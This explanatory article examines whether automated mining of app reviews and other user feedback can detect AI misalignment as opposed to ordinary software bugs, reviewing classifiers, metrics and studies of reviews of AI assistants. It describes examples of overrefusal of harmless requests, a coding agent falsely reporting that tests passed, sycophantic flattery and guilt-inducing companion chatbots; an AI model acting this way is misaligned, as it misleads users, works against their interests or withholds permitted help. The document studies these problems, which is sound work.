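# Can automated mining of user feedback surface misalignment rather than ordinary bugs?

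## Misalignment, bugs and the kinds of user feedback

Review mining is the automated collection, filtering, classification and summarising of what users write about a product. Software teams mostly apply it to app reviews, to find bug reports and feature requests in more text than anyone could read. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini attract the same kind of feedback. Unlike a calendar app, however, an assistant can also flatter its user, turn down a harmless request, make someone feel guilty for leaving, or mislead them in pursuit of some goal. AI researchers discuss these behaviours as misalignment, and review mining's ability to find them is much less clear than its ability to find crashes.

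Suppose three people complain about the same assistant. One says the app crashes whenever she attaches a photo. Another says the assistant gave the wrong year for a treaty. The third says it praises every idea he shares.

The crash is a software bug, a fault in the code around the model that would exist whatever the model had learned. The wrong date is most likely a capability error, meaning that the model lacked the fact or confused it, and a better-informed model would have got it right. A false or invented statement presented as fact is called a hallucination, a term that doesn't imply the model had a goal. The model praises the business plan because training rewarded praise, even though the software works and the model may be able to identify the plan's flaws. This is misalignment, which is behaviour that a model's training has disposed it to show and that conflicts with its developers'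 intentions or its users' real interests.

Definitions of misalignment differ on whose intentions count. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties misalignment to harm that the developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) allows for the intentions and values of users, communities or society as a whole. The wider definition suits a study of user feedback better, because users can have reason to complain about behavior the developer intended. For example, a company might deliberately build a companion chatbot that makes people feel bad about logging off.

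Google DeepMind also distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by where the reason for a harmful output lies. In misalignment, the reason is intrinsic to the model or its training, so one could in principle predict the output from the model alone. In a mistake, the model lacked some ability or information, as when an assistant jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Showing that a reason is intrinsic takes an experiment. To test for flattery, researchers can give a model the same argument twice, once with a note that the user likes it and once with a note that the user dislikes it, and see whether the verdict changes. A user who complains about praise has seen only the model's outputs, so a classifier that reads only the complaint has to guess whether the cause is a bug, a capability error or misalignment.

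### Unclear borders

Users often mistake a fault in the software around a model for a change in the model itself. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these problems to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a caching bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) capped the length of replies. Only the caching fault was strictly a bug, since the other two changes worked as designed but turned out to be bad decisions.

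Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar case from the year before, in which infrastructure bugs affected the company's models. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. That bug affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users correctly reported that something was wrong but had no way of knowing the cause, and Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

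The border between capability error and misalignment is even harder to draw, because one sentence can contain both. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that feedback in training can teach a model to answer confidently when it does not know. If a model trained this way confidently gives the wrong date for a treaty, the error reflects a gap in knowledge and the confident tone reflects a disposition. CSIS also uses "misaligned" broadly enough to cover a model that misreads the context and advises someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash, which looks like an ordinary mistake under Google DeepMind's test.

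Separating misalignment from ordinary bugs takes work even in a laboratory. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper on models whose behaviour worsens after further training, notes that such training can leave a model less able to recall a fact or resist a misleading user. This raises the model's measured misalignment although its disposition has not changed. The researchers flag any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below that of the model it came from. They also compare models that went through similar training on different content, but someone reading complaints has no such model for comparison.

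### Four behaviours

Most of the misalignment that a user of an assistant might plausibly meet falls under four names.

- **Sycophancy** is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A user shares a plan for a shop with no customers in reach, and the assistant calls it brilliant.
- **Manipulation** is influencing a user by means that bypass or exploit their judgment, such as guilt, pressure or false intimacy. A user says good night, and a companion chatbot replies that it will be lonely all evening.
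- **Overrefusal** is declining a request that is in fact harmless. A programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, and the assistant says it cannot help with violence.
- **Deception** is systematically causing a false belief that serves some goal, as distinct from an honest error. A coding agent repeatedly reports that tests have passed when it never ran them, so that the user will accept the work.

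*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition of manipulation than the one above, requiring that the person lack full awareness or understanding of the influence. This limits what user feedback can reveal, because anyone can notice a refusal, but users have by definition not seen through a successful deception. The same is true of manipulation under the narrower definition.

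Overrefusal can be hard to classify as misalignment or an ordinary bug. Developers often combine a model with separate content filters, so a refusal can come from the model's training or from a filter that is too strict. The two look identical to a programmer who is refused help with a frozen process.

### Where feedback goes and who can read it

| Channel | What the user leaves | Who can read it |
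|---|---|---|
| App reviews | A star rating and usually a short text | Anyone |
| Thumbs ratings | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply or conversation, sometimes with a comment | The developer only |
| In-chat feedback | Remarks in the conversation that show whether the last reply satisfied, such as a correction or thanks | The developer only, unless someone shares the logs |
| Social media posts | Free text, often with screenshots | Anyone, if the post is public |
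| Complaints to regulators | A written account of harm or bad practice | The agency and its partners; others through records requests |

Public channels let outsiders compare rival products. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), for instance, covers app store reviews of six assistants, a comparison that no single company could make from its own thumbs ratings. But public channels generally lack the conversation itself. When a reviewer writes that an assistant lied to him, nobody else can check his account against the transcript.

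Developers can check, but Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback, and this slowed its search for the 2025 bugs. A thumbs-down can therefore let engineers read a conversation they might not otherwise see. Rated conversations may also be kept longer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow a year of trends in the use of Claude because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a shorter time, so its sample for those trends included only people who had chosen to rate a conversation.

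Regulators hold the smallest collection. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about major AI companies from a US Federal Trade Commission database through a public records request. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reported on another batch, obtained the same way, when ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users. These complaints can be serious, but the public usually sees them only if a journalist requests them, and officials remove the names first.

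### From behaviour to detected report

For review mining to find a behaviour, six things have to happen. The behaviour occurs ($O$), the user notices it ($N$), minds it ($M$), blames the assistant for it ($B$) and writes about it ($W$), and the classifier catches the text ($C$). Each step depends on the ones before, so the chance that a given session ends in a detected report is a product of conditional probabilities:

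$$P(\text{detected}) = P(O)\,P(N \mid O)\,P(M \mid O,N)\,P(B \mid O,N,M)\,P(W \mid O,N,M,B)\,P(C \mid O,N,M,B,W)$$

A small value anywhere makes the whole product small, and for misalignment several of the factors look small at once.

User feedback can miss covert behaviour because users may not notice it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most effective manipulation as working without its target fully realising how or why their judgment is shifting. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, then acted on them, and most of these users continued to hold those beliefs.

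A user who does notice misaligned behavior may not mind it, and may even like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which early testers apparently liked.

Users can wrongly blame either themselves or the model. Sharma and colleagues found that, among people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, some blamed the assistant ("you made me do stupid things") and others blamed themselves ("I should have listened to my own intuition"). People who blame themselves have no reason to file a complaint about the software. The Claude Code users, by contrast, blamed the model for what the product around it was doing.

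After noticing a problem, the user has to write about it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, counts a failure only when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back in the chat. It misses cases where the developer throws the code away or fixes it by hand without comment. (The study defines "misalignment" as any failure to do what the developer said or meant, so it includes many capability errors.) A survey can make written feedback more likely by asking for it directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 329 free-text responses by asking users of AI chat tools what frustrated them and what they wished for. But a survey cannot get people to describe something they never noticed.

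Finally, the classifier needs a category that fits the text. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorts online comments about chatbots into risk categories from the US standards agency NIST. It files a user's remark that a Llama model "is censored" under "Safe", as content censorship, so an analyst looking for overrefusal would have to know to search there.

The table below uses invented numbers to follow two problems through 10 million sessions in a month. A login fault affects one session in a thousand, and harmful flattery occurs in one session in fifty.

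| Step | Login fault | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| User notices | 100%: 10,000 | 10%: 20,000 |
| User minds | 95%: 9,500 | 20%: 4,000 |
| User blames the assistant | 90%: 8,550 | 50%: 2,000 |
| User writes about it | 5%: 428 | 1%: 20 |
| Classifier catches the text | 90%: 385 | 50%: 10 |

Flattery is 20 times as common as the login fault but produces about one thirty-eighth as many detected reports. A team that ranked its problems by number of reports would fix the login fault and might never get to the flattery. Even a perfect classifier would find only 20 reports of flattery instead of 10, because users never wrote about nearly all of the cases that go undetected.

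Estimating a problem's frequency from the number of reports is even harder. If only 1% of users noticed the flattery instead of 10%, the same 10 reports would imply 2 million affected sessions, a fifth of the total. A company can check such guesses against its server logs for a login fault, but for flattery it would have to read the conversations. Discovering a problem takes far fewer reports than measuring it, however. Ten clear descriptions of flattery might be enough to make someone investigate, provided they aren't lost among texts that the classifier flagged by mistake.

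### Scoring a classifier

A few standard measures show how badly these reports get lost among the other feedback. Suppose the month brings in 10,000 pieces of feedback, of which the 20 above concern flattery. The base rate, the share of all feedback that belongs to the category, is 0.2%. Suppose also that the classifier flags 40 pieces and that 10 of them are about flattery.

**Precision** is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. **Recall**, the last factor in the chain, is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. **Specificity** is the share of items outside the category that the classifier leaves unflagged, here 9,950 out of 9,980, or 99.7%. Because the category is so rare, even this specificity leaves three false alarms for every correct flag.

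The same measures apply to classifiers that read whole conversations. Sharma and colleagues began with a screening step that used little compute and kept almost 90% of the conversations they were looking for (its recall). The most common severe problem in their data was conversations likely to distort a user's grasp of reality, which had a base rate of 0.076%, or about one in 1,300.

All these scores presuppose that somebody knows the right answers, and in practice the right answers are labels that people have assigned. **Cohen's kappa** measures how far two labellers agree once one has allowed for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

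$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction is large when a category is rare. Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 reviews as complaints about flattery, and 25 of those reviews are marked by both. They agree on 95% of the reviews, but two people marking 5% of reviews at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47.

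Raw agreement can similarly make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their main classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

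## How app-review mining works on ordinary software

Suppose the user whose app crashes when she attaches a photo leaves a two-star review: "Love this app!! Since the update it crashes whenever I attach a photo. Please add folders for old chats. Two stars until you fix it." A review-mining system should turn this into one bug report and one feature request, and discard the rest. *AR-Miner* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system of this kind, and its design is still a good guide to how the steps fit together.

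### One review, step by step

A script first downloads each review with its star rating and date, which all the main app stores supply. Facebook's Android app was already getting more than 2,000 reviews a day in 2014, but many app users leave a star rating without any text. Haering, Stanik and Maalej could collect only 774 reviews with text out of about 5,900 Google Play reviews of the cloud-storage app Nextcloud (*Automatically Matching Bug Reports With Related App Reviews*, 2021).

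The system then splits the text into sentences, each of which keeps the review's rating and date. Splitting matters because people often make several points in one review. McIlroy, Ali and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Automatically Labelling The Types of User Issues*, found that up to 30% of reviews raise more than one type of issue. Older systems also convert each sentence to lowercase, remove punctuation and common words, and reduce the remaining words to their stems. The crash sentence becomes something like "updat crash attach photo". Newer classifiers built on language models can skip most of this cleaning.

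Next comes a filter for uninformative text. Chen and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that ignores word order and scores each class $c$ by how typical the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are of that class:

$$P(c \mid w_1,\dots,w_n) \propto P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c)$$

If "crash" is much more common in informative sentences than in uninformative ones, a sentence containing it gets a higher score for "informative". The researchers estimated these word frequencies from 256 hand-labelled sentences, used them to guess the labels of thousands more, re-estimated the frequencies from the guesses, and repeated.

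Their definition of "uninformative" covers praise, insults, questions and failure reports that are too vague, such as "It doesn't work". This makes sense for a team looking for bugs to fix, but filtering by it would also remove a remark that an assistant "has felt off lately".

A second classifier sorts what is left by type. (Some systems do both jobs at once, with praise as one of the types.) The sample review comes out like this:

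| Sentence | Type | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Love this app!! | Praise | No |
| Since the update it crashes whenever I attach a photo. | Bug report | Yes |
| Please add folders for old chats. | Feature request | Yes |
| Two stars until you fix it. | Other | No |

The system then groups the crash sentence with similar ones from other reviews. AR-Miner does this with a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each sentence as a mixture of them. A sentence asking for emojis and more themes might count half towards an "emoji" group and half towards a "theme" group.

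To decide which groups a developer should look at first, AR-Miner gives each group $g$ a weighted score:

$$\text{score}(g) = w_1\,\text{volume}(g) + w_2\,\text{trend}(g) + w_3\,\text{severity}(g)$$

Volume is the number of sentences in the group, trend is higher if the complaint has recently become more common, and severity is higher if the average star rating is low. In the main test the weights were 0.85, 0 and 0.15, so volume almost entirely determined the ranking. Chen and colleagues justify this by arguing that a small group probably reflects an unusual fault or a few users' own mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for a keyboard app, but it would put a serious behaviour that few users recognise at the bottom of the list.

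Finally, the system checks whether the developers already know about the crash. Haering and colleagues built a tool for this called DeepMatcher. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to convert the review and the title of every existing bug report into lists of 768 numbers, or vectors. It then compares the directions of the review's vector $a$ and each bug report's vector $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

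A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, even if they share few words. DeepMatcher could therefore pair "attach a photo" with a bug report about uploading images. It averages only the nouns' vectors, because in early trials verbs such as "crash" and "freeze" made reports about unrelated parts of an app look similar. The developer sees the three closest bug reports and decides whether any describes the same fault.

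### Early systems and their scores

Researchers usually combine precision and recall into one number, the **F1 score**:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. The imagined flattery classifier with 25% precision and 50% recall would score 0.33.

AR-Miner's filter for informative sentences scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on reviews of four Android apps, where only 35.1% of sentences were informative. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers trained 50 versions of the filter for each app and kept the one that did best on the test set. Grouping worked less well. The researchers checked one group per app, and F1 ranged from 0.42 for complaints about lag in the game Temple Run 2 to 0.66 for requests for more themes in the SwiftKey keyboard.

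SwiftKey's developers ran a forum where users voted on what they wanted, which also allowed a test of the whole system. Seven of the forum's top ten items appeared in AR-Miner's top ten. Nine of the forum's ten were feature requests and one was a bug, so the result is better evidence that AR-Miner finds popular requests than that it finds faults. With AR-Miner, 2,000 Facebook reviews took about half an hour of human work, against an estimated 7.4 hours by hand.

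In 2015 Walid Maalej and Hadeer Nabil published a classifier that sorts whole reviews into bug reports, feature requests, descriptions of the user's experience, and "ratings", which only repeat the stars in words. Maalej, Kurtanović and colleagues (2016), in *On the automatic classification of app reviews*, gave fuller results. Students labelled 4,400 reviews, two students to each review, and the researchers tried many combinations of clues. Some of the results for bug reports were:

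| What the classifier uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of keywords | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| The star rating alone | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Single words | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Word pairs, star rating, sentiment | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Single words, word pairs, star rating, tense | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The star rating alone did about as well as all the words in the review. Maalej and colleagues also suggest that recall may matter more than precision for bug reports, because missing a critical fault is worse than reading a few irrelevant reviews. A team that agreed would choose the version with 98% recall and accept the extra false alarms.

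The best F1 scores for the other types were similar, at 0.85 for feature requests and 0.92 for user experiences. However, the researchers trained and tested only on reviews that both students classified the same way, so the test left out the ambiguous cases that a working system would have to handle. McIlroy and colleagues, whose issue types include privacy complaints, report lower scores of 66% precision and 65% recall.

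DeepMatcher's test used 200 reviews of Firefox, the media player VLC, the messaging app Signal and Nextcloud. Two people first confirmed that each review described a problem, so the results don't include classification errors. For 109 of the 200 reviews, at least one of the tool's three suggested bug reports was a match. Of the other 91, the tool missed a match for 44, and the researchers could find no matching bug report for 47. The headline success rate of 71% excludes those 47 reviews.

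The 47 unmatched complaints may be the most useful result, because they describe problems the developers had apparently never recorded. In 35 of the correct matches, the user's review came before the developers' own bug report, by 490 days on average. So reviews can reveal ordinary faults that a team doesn't know about, or at least hasn't written down.

Research on mining app reviews grew quickly. *Analysing app reviews for software engineering* (Dąbrowski, Letier and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 182 papers from 2012 to 2020, more than half of them from the last three years, and counted nine types of analysis. *Mining and searching app reviews for requirements engineering* (Perini and Susi, 2023) re-tested tools that extract opinions about an app's features and tools that search for reviews of a given feature. Both kinds did worse than their original papers had reported.

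### Apps and datasets a classifier has not seen

In *Evaluating Software User Feedback Classifiers on Unseen Apps, Datasets, and Metadata*, Devine, Koh and Blincoe (2021) tested whether classifiers work on apps they were not trained on. They trained DistilBERT classifiers to recognise bug reports and feature requests, using seven labelled datasets from earlier studies: five of app reviews, one of forum posts and one of tweets.

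Classifiers did only slightly worse on new apps from the same dataset. The average F1 score for bug reports was 0.71 when the test covered apps from the training data and 0.65 when it covered only unfamiliar ones. For feature requests it was 0.58 and 0.51. Devine and colleagues see no meaningful difference in most cases, because only 4 of their 11 comparisons were statistically significant. This is probably a bit generous, since scores were lower on unfamiliar apps in 9 of the 11, and each test compared just five runs with five others, too few to detect any but fairly large gaps.

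Moving to a different dataset cost far more, as the average F1 scores show:

| Training data | Bug reports | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| All the other datasets together | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| No labelled feedback | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The last row shows results for a "zero-shot" classifier, a language model given only the name of the category, such as "bug report", and no examples. On average, it did better than a classifier trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. The worst bug classifier was trained on forum posts and scored between 0.11 and 0.28 on the other datasets. One classifier trained on a small set of app reviews scored zero for feature requests on every other dataset.

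Part of the trouble is that people write differently on different platforms. Another is that research teams disagree about what counts as a bug report, so a classifier that reproduces one team's labels well can still be wrong by another's. Devine and colleagues recommend that a team label some of its own feedback, use labelled data from the same platform if it can't, and fall back on zero-shot classification if neither is possible.

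One of the seven datasets came from Maalej and colleagues, who had reported F1 scores of 0.88 for bug reports and 0.85 for feature requests. Devine and colleagues could use less than half of it because the other reviews did not identify the app. On the usable reviews, their newer model scored 0.36 for bug reports and 0.54 for feature requests, even though it had trained on the same dataset. The 1,438 usable reviews included only about 137 bug reports, which is little to learn from, and the researchers did little tuning. Still, the gap suggests that a published score depends a lot on how a team selects and splits its data.

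All these tests used the same two categories. A team looking for complaints about flattery or manipulation would change the category as well as the app, so it would probably need new labels and new tests.

### What language models changed

With a large language model, a team can describe a category in a prompt instead of labelling hundreds of examples. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, used such models to judge how innovative app updates were and how original the suggestions in product reviews were. The models beat older classifiers on F1. They performed best after further training on experts' labels but did well without it. This is encouraging for detecting misalignment, because misalignment, like originality, has to be judged and can't be captured by a list of keywords.

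Usability complaints are a closer test. Wellhausen, Reinhardt and Schneider (2026), in *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label 300 reviews as relevant or irrelevant to usability. The reviews were of a driving app (BlitzerDE), a supermarket app (Lidl Plus) and a music-making app (FL Studio). GPT-4.1 labelled 239 of them correctly, or about 80%. Labelling every review irrelevant would have scored 51%, since about half were relevant. Precision ranged from 73% to 79% across the apps, and recall from 84% to 93%.

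Two trained people did not fully agree on these reviews either. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for BlitzerDE, 0.70 for Lidl Plus and 0.61 for FL Studio. Kappa between GPT-4.1 and the final human labels was 0.55 for Lidl Plus and 0.63 for FL Studio. The paper reports 0.34 for BlitzerDE, but its own counts, precision and recall imply about 0.57. If 0.57 is right, the model was roughly as reliable as a person on FL Studio and somewhat less reliable on the other two apps. Newer models would probably do better, though a score against human labels means less where humans disagree.

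The wording of the prompt made a large difference in a trial on ten BlitzerDE reviews. The first prompt caught every relevant review but had only 33% precision, while the third had 67% precision and 67% recall. Ten reviews are too few to measure the effect, but the trade-off is plausible because a stricter description of the category excludes more false alarms and also more real cases. Nowak and colleagues found that refining a prompt further gained little once experts had carefully designed and checked it. Much of the effort that used to go into labelling examples therefore now goes into defining the category, though a team still needs labelled examples to test its definition.

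Language models can also make finer distinctions than positive and negative. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2025), in *What About Emotions?*, adapted a scheme of eight emotions to app reviews and labelled 1,112 sentences from 257 apps. A complaint about occasional syncing trouble and a complaint that an app is "very invasive" are both negative, but the first expresses mild disappointment and the second a loss of trust. GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same guidelines as the human labellers. The models saved much manual work and agreed substantially with the human labels, but the researchers still consider full automation difficult.

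This could help with complaints about an assistant's behaviour, since someone who feels manipulated may describe the feeling more clearly than its cause. But a label such as "distrust" doesn't identify the cause, which might be a manipulative reply, a privacy setting or a surprise charge. There are also few good tests for such uses. *Feature Request Analysis and Processing* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 140 studies, lists high-quality benchmarks for language models among the things the field still needs.

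### Why bugs suit the method

Review mining works well on bugs in large part because users notice bugs and dislike them. A user whose app crashes usually gives it a low rating, which is why Maalej and colleagues could learn so much from stars alone. Ratings of one or two stars and the phrases "every time", "last update" and "please fix" were among the strongest clues in one of their bug classifiers.

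Users can also name the part of the app that failed, and a tool like DeepMatcher, which matches complaints to bug reports, depends on this. DeepMatcher did best on Nextcloud, where it found a match for 89% of the complaints that had one, and worst on VLC, with 51%. VLC's developers filled their bug reports with technical terms, and users and developers shared only 11% of their nouns, compared with 25% for Nextcloud.

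A developer can then try to reproduce the fault. Reviews rarely include the necessary steps, so Tang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *App Review Driven Collaborative Bug Finding*, took them from bug reports for similar apps. Their tool, BugRMSys, takes a bug report from one app and looks for a similar complaint in the reviews of a comparable app. For example, a bug report for the browser Brave described a problem with synchronising devices by QR code, and a Firefox user had complained of something similar. The researchers followed the steps from the Brave report in Firefox, reproduced the fault within minutes and reported it. Firefox's developers confirmed it four days later.

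Across six apps, Tang and colleagues reproduced and reported 20 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed six and fixed four by the time of the paper. A user of the messaging app Wire had described one of the bugs in a review four years earlier, with enough information to act on, but nobody had done so. Wire's developers fixed it within a day once they had a proper bug report.

Reproducing a bug also confirms the user's report and lets the developer check the repair by repeating the steps to see whether the app still crashes. Issue trackers are built around these two checks. Niu and colleagues describe a typical bug report as moving from unconfirmed to confirmed, then to assigned, resolved, verified and closed.

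A behavioural fault in an assistant may fail any of these conditions. A deceived user does not see the fault. A flattered user may see it and like it, then leave a five-star review with a line of praise that the filter discards. A user whom a companion chatbot has made to feel guilty may dislike the experience but be unable to name a feature at fault, and "it makes me feel bad" looks much like the purely emotional reviews that AR-Miner removes. Overrefusal is the fault most like a crash, because the user sees the refusal, usually dislikes it and can say what she asked for.

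Reproducing the fault can be difficult for all four behaviours. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the review probably won't include the prompt, and the reply may have depended on a long earlier conversation. A developer can at least resend a refused request, but to confirm flattery she would have to compare the model's verdicts across many pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion. A successful fix might only make the flattery less frequent, so she would have to repeat the comparison to know whether it had worked.

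## What people complain about in reviews of AI assistants

Review mining most clearly identifies complaints about signing in, prices, advertisements and servers in reviews of AI assistants. People also complain about how the models behave, but the usual methods tend to split these complaints up or merge them with something else.

### Reviews of six assistants

*What Users Think of Generative AI* draws on 54,748 reviews of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, collected in May 2026. Removing duplicates, non-English reviews and reviews shorter than ten words left 17,012. The length rule alone removed about two-thirds of the English reviews. These were mostly brief praise and averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 3.5 for the reviews that remained. But the rule would also discard a short report of harmful advice, such as "It told my son to stop his medication."

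The researchers grouped the reviews with BERTopic, a topic model that compares texts by meaning. A small language model converted each review into 384 numbers, a second step reduced these to five, and a clustering algorithm grouped reviews that lay close together, with at least 30 reviews per group. This produced 63 groups, which the researchers merged into 24 topics and named by hand, and left 27% of the reviews without a topic. A separate classifier, which its developers had trained on tweets, labelled each review positive, neutral or negative.

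| Topic | Reviews | Share negative |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 65 | 91% |
| Signing in and accounts | 566 | 89% |
| Server errors | 163 | 83% |
| Subscriptions and pricing | 388 | 73% |
| Replies in Chinese, distrust of a Chinese company | 253 | 47% |
| All reviews | 17,012 | 38% |

These percentages are rates within each topic, so they don't show where most of the negative reviews are. The first four topics together contain about 980 of the roughly 6,450 negative reviews in the collection, or 15%. The rest are spread across larger, vaguer topics or have no topic.

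None of the 20 topics the paper lists is about flattery, manipulation, refusals or deception, and the four it omits are smaller than any it lists. Two of the listed topics come close to describing the model's conduct. One combines distrust of DeepSeek's Chinese origin with complaints that it answered English questions in Chinese, which is a fault in the model but probably one of capability rather than alignment. The other is a group of 84 reviews, more of them about Copilot than any other assistant, whose typical words include "love" and "friend". These users might be describing a pleasant tone or the false intimacy that can make a chatbot manipulative, and the topic label isn't enough to tell which.

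The missing topics are weak evidence that users don't write about such conduct. If 0.2% of these reviews complained of flattery, there would be 34 of them, barely enough to form a group even if everyone used similar words. BERTopic also did badly on abstract complaints. Two people sorted 300 of the reviews into 12 themes and agreed on 62.7% of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.544. After they settled their disagreements, BERTopic's kappa with the final labels was only 0.241. It matched 75% of the reviews that people filed under accounts, where words such as "phone" and "email" recur, but none of those filed under trust or privacy. Reviews on abstract themes often ended up in a topic of general praise. The human coders' themes didn't separate out conduct well either, since one theme combined accuracy, hallucination and helpfulness.

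The sentiment labels are more reliable. The two coders had a kappa of 0.89 on sentiment. When the classifier called a review negative, they agreed about 90% of the time. But sentiment is a poor measure of how badly an assistant behaves. Claude had the largest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%, and Copilot the smallest, at 25.3%. Negative reviews about signing in made up 8.3% of Claude's total and less than 1% of every other assistant's, apparently because Claude required a phone number.

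The collection also covers a short period. The researchers took at most 8,000 Google Play reviews per app, and ChatGPT gets so many that all of its usable reviews date from May 2026. The collection therefore misses the reviews users wrote when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter them.

### Other AI apps and mental health chatbots

Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *What Users Value and Critique*, studied 292 Android apps that advertise AI features, including homework helpers, document scanners and photo editors. They used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to pick out 894,000 reviews that discuss those features, summarise each point in a review in at most three words, and label its sentiment. Two people checked 213 of these summaries and accepted 92%. The researchers then sorted the negative summaries into 15 topics.

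Scanner faults were the largest topic, with 62,598 reviews. "AI Misbehavior" was ninth, with 25,974, and "Censorship" fourteenth, with 19,582. The censorship topic covers content filtering and probably includes many overrefusals, along with some justified refusals. It makes up about 2% of the AI-related reviews, which is easily enough for a topic model to find. "AI Misbehavior" is less useful for finding misalignment than its name suggests, because the paper describes it as "Ineffective and misuse of AI", which could cover a useless answer as well as a manipulative one.

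Three words also leave little room to summarize a complaint about conduct. One reviewer wrote of an app's chat characters that "they get uncomfy for no reason". Chhetri and colleagues quote this as an example of incoherent dialogue, but it might describe an overrefusal. Flattery is even harder to detect, because a review by a user who enjoys it might get a positive label and a summary like "supportive answers". The researchers grouped positive and negative summaries separately, so this review would not appear among the problems.

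Rahman and Chaudhry (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps*, looked more directly for reviews about conduct. They analysed 65,948 reviews of five therapy chatbots, including Wysa and Woebot, and reported how many concerned each of 22 ethical issues. Privacy came up in 17.2% of reviews, emotional dependency in 8.3% and avoidance of harm in 6.7%. Review mining would be a good way to find emotional dependency if 8.3% of reviewers really had described it.

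However, these figures depend on a loose match between words and labels. A topic model produced lists of words, and a second model matched each list to an ethical issue. For example, it matched a list with "chat", "bot", "response" and "friendly" to emotional dependency, and one with "free", "pay", "subscription" and "money" to human well-being. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how many users had each concern.

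Smaller studies with a narrower focus have been better at finding complaints about conduct. According to Rahman and Chaudhry's summary, Haque and Rubya examined 6,245 reviews of ten mental health chatbots and found that users can become overly attached and prefer the app to friends and family. Researchers have also searched reviews of the companion app Replika for complaints about unwanted advances, and reviews of AI apps for reports of hallucinations, and found both. Reviews do contain some complaints about conduct, but a general list of topics is a poor way to find them.

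### Who writes reviews

*Voice of the Users* (Tizard, Rietz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,040 software users and found that only 18% had ever written an app review.

| Group | Had written an app review |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 6.6% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 34.0% |
| Women | 14.5% |
| Men | 20.3% |
| Has worked in software | 27.5% |
| Has not worked in software | 16.3% |

Most respondents were students, and only 61 were under 18, so the percentages are rough. Still, the low figure for teenagers matters because some of the most serious allegations against chatbots concern them.

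A second survey, of 936 people, asked why they had not complained when software disappointed them. The main reasons were that they looked for an existing answer, switched to another app or thought a fix would take too long. Among people who had written app reviews, 65% had wanted to show appreciation and 35% to show dissatisfaction. About two-thirds of those who had given a star rating had done so only when the app prompted them. A company can therefore affect its ratings by choosing when to prompt users, and an assistant that prompted them after a flattering reply would presumably collect more praise.

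*A Study of Gender Discussions in Mobile Apps* (2023) cites an analysis of 438,707 Google Play reviews in which women left fewer reviews than men and gave higher ratings. According to *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024), users from more collectivist cultures write longer feedback, so discarding short feedback changes whose opinions are counted.

App stores also limit what researchers can collect. Apple's public feed returns only recent reviews, and it provided usable data for just three of the six assistants. *Knowledge Graph Development for App Store Data Modeling* (2019) describes the resulting "app sampling problem", in which apps with complete review data differ in price, rating and download rank from apps with partial data or none.

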